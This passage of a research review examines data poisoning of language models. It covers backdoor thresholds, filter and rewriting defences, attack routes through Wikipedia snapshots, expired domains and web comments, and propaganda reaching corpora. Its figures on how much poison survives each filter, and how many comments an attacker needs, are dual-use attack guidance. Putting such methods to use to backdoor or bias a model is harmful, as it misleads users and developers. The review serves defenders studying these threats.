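| Running a command (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) | Pretraining and clean later training, up to 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | About 500,000, with the ordinary-looking trigger |

For the ordinary-looking trigger in the last row, the researchers tested only 250, 2,500 and about 500,000 documents, so the real threshold could be far below 500,000. Even so, the figure of 250 applies to one easy behaviour, so a developer can't treat it as a safe limit for others.

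### What a word cut-off would cost

Suppose that the developer decides to remove every word that occurs too seldom to rule out a 250-document attack. An idealised corpus gives a rough idea of the cost. Let it have *V* distinct words that follow Zipf's law exactly, with *α* equal to 1 and the rarest word occurring once. The word at rank *r* then occurs *V*/*r* times, so the words that occur fewer than *k* times are those ranked below *V*/*k*. They make up

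$$1 - \frac{1}{k} \ \text{ of the vocabulary and about } \ \frac{\ln k}{\ln V + 0.58} \ \text{ of the text}$$

When *k* is 250, that is 99.6% of the vocabulary. With 100 million distinct words, it is also about 29% of the text, because 5.5 divided by 19.0 is 0.29. (A cut-off would have to be slightly above 250 to catch a trigger that occurs exactly 250 times, but this barely changes the result.)

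Deleting 29% of the words would leave most sentences unreadable, but words below the cut-off probably make up much less of real text. In an ideal Zipf corpus as long as the one that Franz and Brants counted, about 205 million distinct words would pass their cut-off of 200. Only 13.6 million did in the real corpus, so word counts on the web fall off faster than the formula assumes.

A rule that deletes every document containing a word below the cut-off would remove too much data, even if such words were a small fraction of the text. If they made up only 1% of running words and were scattered at random, the chance that a 500-word page contained none would be $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Rare words tend to cluster on the same pages, so more than 0.7% of pages would survive, but the rule would still delete a very large share of the data. A word cut-off is practical only if the developer deletes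 just the rare words from each document.

In the formula, the share of text lost rises only with the logarithm of the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 250 to 2,500 increases the ideal corpus's loss from 29% to 41% of the text, while an attacker would need ten times as many uses of the trigger to get past it. A fixed cut-off also removes a smaller share of a larger corpus, because ordinary words occur more often in it while the number of poisoned documents stays about the same. At a trillion words, the ideal corpus would lose 22% instead of 29%. Neither effect helps against a trigger made of common words.

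### What a document filter has to catch

A filter that scores whole documents doesn't have to find all the poison. It only has to leave too little for the attack to work. If the corpus contains *N* poisoned documents and 100 are harmless, as they were in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the filter must catch at least

$$1 - \frac{100}{N}$$

of them. For 250 documents that is 60%, and for 2,500 it is 96%. These figures are illustrations, since the harmless number depends on the behaviour and nobody has tested filters in this way. An attacker who can plant more documents than necessary can therefore turn an easy target into a very hard one.

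Catching 60% on average isn't quite enough. If the filter caught each of the 250 documents independently with a probability of 60%, more than 100 would get through nearly half the time. To keep the number at 100 or below about 98% of the time, it would have to catch 66%. In practice the documents wouldn't be independent, because poison from one attacker tends to look alike, so a filter is more likely to catch nearly all of it or nearly none. An average of 66% across many attacks could mean that a third of them succeed completely.

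The filters described in earlier sections give some sense of what is achievable, although their developers tested them on other tasks. The best one that Furukawa and Oprea tried caught 39% of the poison, which would leave 153 of 250 documents. ONION found 76% of the nonsense words in one test, and catching documents at the same rate would leave 60 of 250. The combined filter from He and colleagues removed 93% of the poison from the news data, which would leave about 18 of 250 documents but 175 of 2,500.

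The near-constant count may also explain why that last filter failed in its own test. The attacker poisoned a fifth of about 108,000 examples, and 7% of the poisoned examples survived the filter. That left about 1,500, far more than most of the fine-tuning attacks in the table needed.

A filter can meet these targets even if nearly everything it removes is clean. If it caught 150 of the 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion and removed 1% of the clean ones, only about one in 67,000 of the documents it removed would be poisoned. The attack would still fail if the remaining 100 poisoned documents were too few for it to work. Precision is therefore a poor way to judge a filter for this purpose, and the drawback to consider is how much useful text it deletes.

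Deleting 60% of the corpus at random would also cut 250 poisoned documents to about 100, so a filter is worth having only if it removes a much larger share of the poisoned documents than of the clean text.

Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders because the developer can inspect the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the poison. That advantage is smaller if the attacker can guess which filters the developer will use. Anthropic also argues that the exact number of documents was never an attacker's main difficulty, because writing 250 documents is easy and making sure a developer's corpus includes them is harder.

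## Does poison scattered across the web reach the training corpus?

Most research on poisoning assumes the poison is already in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways an attacker could get it there.

One poisoning method uses expired web addresses. The makers of large image datasets often publish only a list of links and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. If a site has closed, anyone can buy its address and supply different pictures. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, in a private copy, and a model trained on that copy mislabelled a chosen picture 60% of the time. They found no sign that anyone had used this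 method in the two datasets they checked.

A dataset's maker can prevent this by publishing a hash of every file, so that users can reject any picture that has changed. The makers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted such checks. But strict checking also discards images with harmless changes. About 175 million of LAION-400M's images had changed at least slightly within five months of its release, and none of the sites the researchers inspected looked malicious.

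Expired addresses matter less for text, because archives such as Common Crawl store the pages themselves. The other method targets Wikipedia. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but developers train on copies that Wikipedia makes on a published schedule. If an attacker makes a malicious edit just before an article is copied, the edit stays in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer reverses it on Wikipedia an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. Wikipedia could make this harder by copying articles in random order, or by holding back new edits until trusted moderators have had time to reverse bad ones.

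### Poison that survives fine-tuning

Poison in the pretraining corpus does little harm if later training removes its effects. To test whether it does, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models into chatbots on clean examples of helpful and safe answers, and checked how much of four planted behaviours remained.

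Three of the four attacks survived safety training. One used a trigger that made the models answer in gibberish, in some cases for every prompt. Another used a trigger that made them repeat the text they had been given, which could expose a company's private instructions. A third needed no trigger and made the models rate one product above another, or a false statement above a true one, for every user. The fourth was supposed to make models comply with harmful requests, but safety training overwrote it, although the trigger still made some replies incoherent.

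The gibberish attack also survived when only 0.001% of the tokens, or a million, were poisoned. With 100,000 poisoned tokens, it did not clearly survive. This fits the result from Souly and colleagues, whose gibberish attack failed with about 168,000 poisoned tokens and worked with 420,000.

Zhang and colleagues didn't run any filters on their poison. They expected a perplexity filter to catch the gibberish, but thought the biased comparisons and repeated prompts would pass most filters because they are ordinary English.

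They also argued that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of a corpus through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison nearly 0.3% of that data. But Wikipedia's share varies a lot between corpora. It makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a more recent open corpus, where the same attack would poison about 0.004%. In a corpus of a billion documents, that would still be 44,000, many more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed.

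### Comments on ordinary web pages

Almost everything in Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, so an attacker who wants to reach more of the corpus has to poison ordinary websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied one way to do that, which is to post comments on other people's pages. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that such a comment ends up in a training corpus:

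$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

The researchers looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release. They replaced existing comments with poison in saved copies of pages, rather than posting on real websites. The poison consisted of question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. The researchers then ran the pages through the tools that Dolma 3's developers had published. The last column below applies their percentages to a million crawled pages.

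| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole chain lets through about 0.13%. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because two pages with the same comment otherwise differ.

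Advertisements didn't work as a route into the training corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because a browser fills them by running code after the page loads, and Common Crawl doesn't run that code. Even on 10,000 pages loaded in a full browser, none of the extractable text came from an advertiser.

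### How many comments an attacker would need

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is loose, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents in the corpus. The 0.13% figure also assumes an attacker who comments on every page with a comment section, which would mean 68 million comments in a crawl of two billion pages.

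A smaller attack is more realistic. To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages chosen at random. If they skipped pages without comments, they would need to post only about 6,300 comments, since about 4% would reach the corpus. But 250 short comments contain roughly 12,500 tokens, about 1/34 as many as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so they might not be enough to plant the same backdoor.

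These estimates could easily be too favourable to the attacker. About 23% of the pages with comments had a form that worked without an account, and counting only those pages lowers the 0.13% to 0.03%. Many sites also have spam filters and moderators that don't show up in a saved copy of the page. Graf and colleagues tested only one curation pipeline, and the large AI companies may crawl and filter differently.

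### The filters judge the page

The chain of filters rejected about 95% of the poisoned pages, but also nearly as large a share of the clean ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the poisoned versions. The false acceptance rate (5.5%) and false rejection rate (92.8%) therefore add up to 98.3%, compared with 100% for deleting pages at random.

The filters do little against the poison because they score whole pages. On a page with 500 other words, a 37-word comment is about 7% of the text, so it would barely change an average over the page, such as the average word frequency that Seo and colleagues' filter uses. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, and survival didn't rise significantly. But survival depended mostly on the rest of the page, so this result is only weak evidence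 that the filters can withstand an attacker who adapts to them.

Dolma 3's pipeline doesn't include a rarity filter, so HALFLIFE doesn't measure how well one would work. A filter that scored each comment separately would catch gibberish and strange trigger words more easily than one that scored the whole page. But it would find little unusual text in a comment recommending one well-known car maker over another.

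### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this rewriting. They took 257 to 310 poisoned documents of each type that had passed every filter and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and passages that repeated an instruction word for word survived in 1.0%. In documents that paired a trigger string with a harmful answer, the trigger survived in 6.7%, but the substance of the answer survived in 70.0%. Claims written in ordinary prose, such as the claim that pilots prefer one aircraft maker to another, survived in 65.3%.

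If an attacker had 250 documents of each kind in the corpus, rewriting would leave about 3 with gibberish, 17 with the trigger string and 163 with the claim. The first two numbers are far below the 100 documents that had no effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments. This supports the earlier suggestion that paraphrasing works best against triggers that depend on exact wording.

A filter for odd text would catch much the same poison as rewriting, so using both would add little protection against a false claim in normal English. Rewriting might even help such a claim, because it turns a careless comment into a sentence that reads like an encyclopedia entry.

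### From the corpus to the model

Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text to find out whether comments of this kind affect a model. The poison favoured one company in each of three pairs: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models did so between 51% and 57% of the time. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, at different poison rates.

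| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% | Pretrained, 0.01% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The shift after pretraining is clear at every model size. At the lowest poison rate, it grows with model size, probably because larger models were trained on more text and therefore more poison. The smallest model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens, and they shifted by similar amounts (9.5 and 11.1 points). This is some evidence that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data for biased opinions as well as backdoors.

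Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The 2.6-point effect that remained in the 1.3-billion-parameter model could be chance, because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies. When the poison had no labels marking the question and the answer, so that it looked most like a normal comment, the largest model ended up 0.3 points below the clean one.

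Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that biased comparisons survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and different amounts of poison, so it's unclear which result better predicts what would happen in a commercial chatbot. Graf and colleagues tested only preferences between companies, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning would remove a backdoor planted through comments.

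### Checking who wrote each part of a page

Graf and colleagues suggest several defences that don't depend on the poison's wording or require anyone to recognise a false claim. A developer could separate comments from the main text of a page, then delete them or filter them more strictly. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat text that users recently added as riskier.

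Deleting all comments would remove useful text. Comments include corrections and first-hand experience, and on a question-and-answer site the users write nearly everything. Filtering comments separately would lose less. The developer would have to run these checks before any rewriting, because rewriting could make it impossible to tell a comment from the article above it.

Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating repetitive comments. A few companies could make a large difference, because 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, a publishing system.

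### Medical misinformation

False medical claims could do more harm than a preference for one car maker. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used open training corpus. They added medical misinformation written by AI, and corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medically harmful output. The usual open benchmarks for medical models didn't reveal which models had been poisoned.

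NIST describes a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, of which 0.001% would be 110 million tokens. An attacker might need far less if the absolute amount of poison again matters more than its share of the corpus.

The team's defence checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. If a model recommended the invented herb quillamint for migraine, the check would find no such link in the graph and could flag the answer, however many web pages had made the claim. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content that poisoned models produced.

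That figure doesn't measure how often the check would wrongly flag correct advice. An out-of-date graph would presumably flag new treatments. The approach suits medicine because experts have already compiled many of the relevant facts. It would be much harder to build a graph that could settle which car is more comfortable or who is to blame for a war.

### Chatbots that repeat what they find online

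Many reports of poisoned chatbots involve live web search rather than training. Chatbots often search the web while answering, so a false page can affect a reply without changing the model's parameters. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an article naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Despite the title, they almost certainly found the article through live search, because companies don't retrain their chatbots every day.

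A case from June 2026 looks similar. Members of a Reddit group that tries to mislead AI models had been spreading a false story that the US vice president, JD Vance, had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's AI answers then stated that Vance had infected President Trump and that both men were dead. The group's posts seem to be only part of the cause, since the AI also invented connections between its sources.

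Filtering the training data can't prevent either kind of error. The search company has to choose better sources, and it can block a bad site as soon as someone notices it.

The same distinction matters for the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, had warned that the network's real audience appeared to be chatbots rather than people. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of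 the time.

A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), found much less of this. It put 13 questions about Kremlin claims to four chatbots, several times each, and checked all 416 answers by hand. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was unverified. Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions on which reliable sources had published little. The study criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting some answers that had labelled the claim as disinformation.

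They conclude that gaps in reliable coverage explain the citations better than deliberate manipulation does. Both explanations can be true, however, because a network that publishes millions of articles can fill those gaps on purpose. Neither study measured whether Pravda articles had changed the models through training.

### Floods in the training data

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those 40,000 pages are a tiny part of an archive of billions, but they could be a large part of what it holds on a narrow subject.

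DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from those pages, because most of them didn't exist yet when the model's training data ended in December 2023. The model was Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. DFRLab tested older propaganda instead, by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether it continued the text word for word. The model reproduced almost all of an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT making false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023.

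There is less evidence that other campaigns reached the training data. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording. Many pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, showed their text only when a browser ran the page's code, so Common Crawl saved empty pages with no text to train on.

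DFRLab's tests show that some propaganda reached one model, but not that it changed the model's answers to ordinary questions. Even so, DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data.

The best evidence of such an effect comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, then searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for documents that shared long passages with them. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%.

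Waight and colleagues then gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model extra training on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web text and other state-controlled news also moved the answers in that direction, but less. Extra training on one kind of article probably has a stronger effect than the same articles scattered through a whole corpus, so the experiment doesn't show how much a commercial model has shifted. But commercial chatbots do show the expected pattern. In 75.3% of Waight and colleagues' blind comparisons, human judges rated the answer to a question about China as more favourable when the question was in Chinese.

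The researchers believe this influence has so far been unintentional, which would mean it isn't poisoning. But an attacker could use the same route deliberately. A rarity filter would keep text repeated this often, just as it would have kept a slogan repeated by Tay's users. Deduplicating whole documents would miss documents that share only a few passages.

Blocking known propaganda sites would also miss most of the matching documents, because only 12% came from a known government or news site. The rest were copies or quotations on other sites, so a record of where the developer found the text wouldn't show who wrote it.

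### When other sources disappear

The newest measurements suggest that a source can gain influence without publishing more. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, traced state media in FineWeb, a large open corpus built from Common Crawl. State media made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages, but the proportion of those pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent public broadcasters blocking crawlers while controlled outlets mostly stayed available.

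The figures depend on how the researchers classified each outlet. They applied labels from 2025 to every year, and those labels count the US government's Voice of America as controlled. With labels from 2022, the proportion rises from 33% to 82%. An article from a government-controlled outlet isn't necessarily false.

Small languages are much more exposed. State media supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and more than half of those pages came from controlled outlets. A filter that counted words separately for each language could therefore treat a government's preferred phrases as normal.

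Some developers therefore judge the content directly. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter Russian-language web pages for state propaganda, partly by topic. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as the war in Ukraine and gay rights, so the text that remains online is one-sided. This kind of filter can remove propaganda that is so common that a frequency-based filter would keep it. But it requires the developer to decide which subjects and governments to distrust, and it may remove honest writing on those subjects.

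Frequency-based filtering would be less useful against people who want to damage models in general. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks for help feeding bad training data to AI companies' crawlers. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies, according to Futurism. It is unknown how much of the project's material has reached a training corpus.
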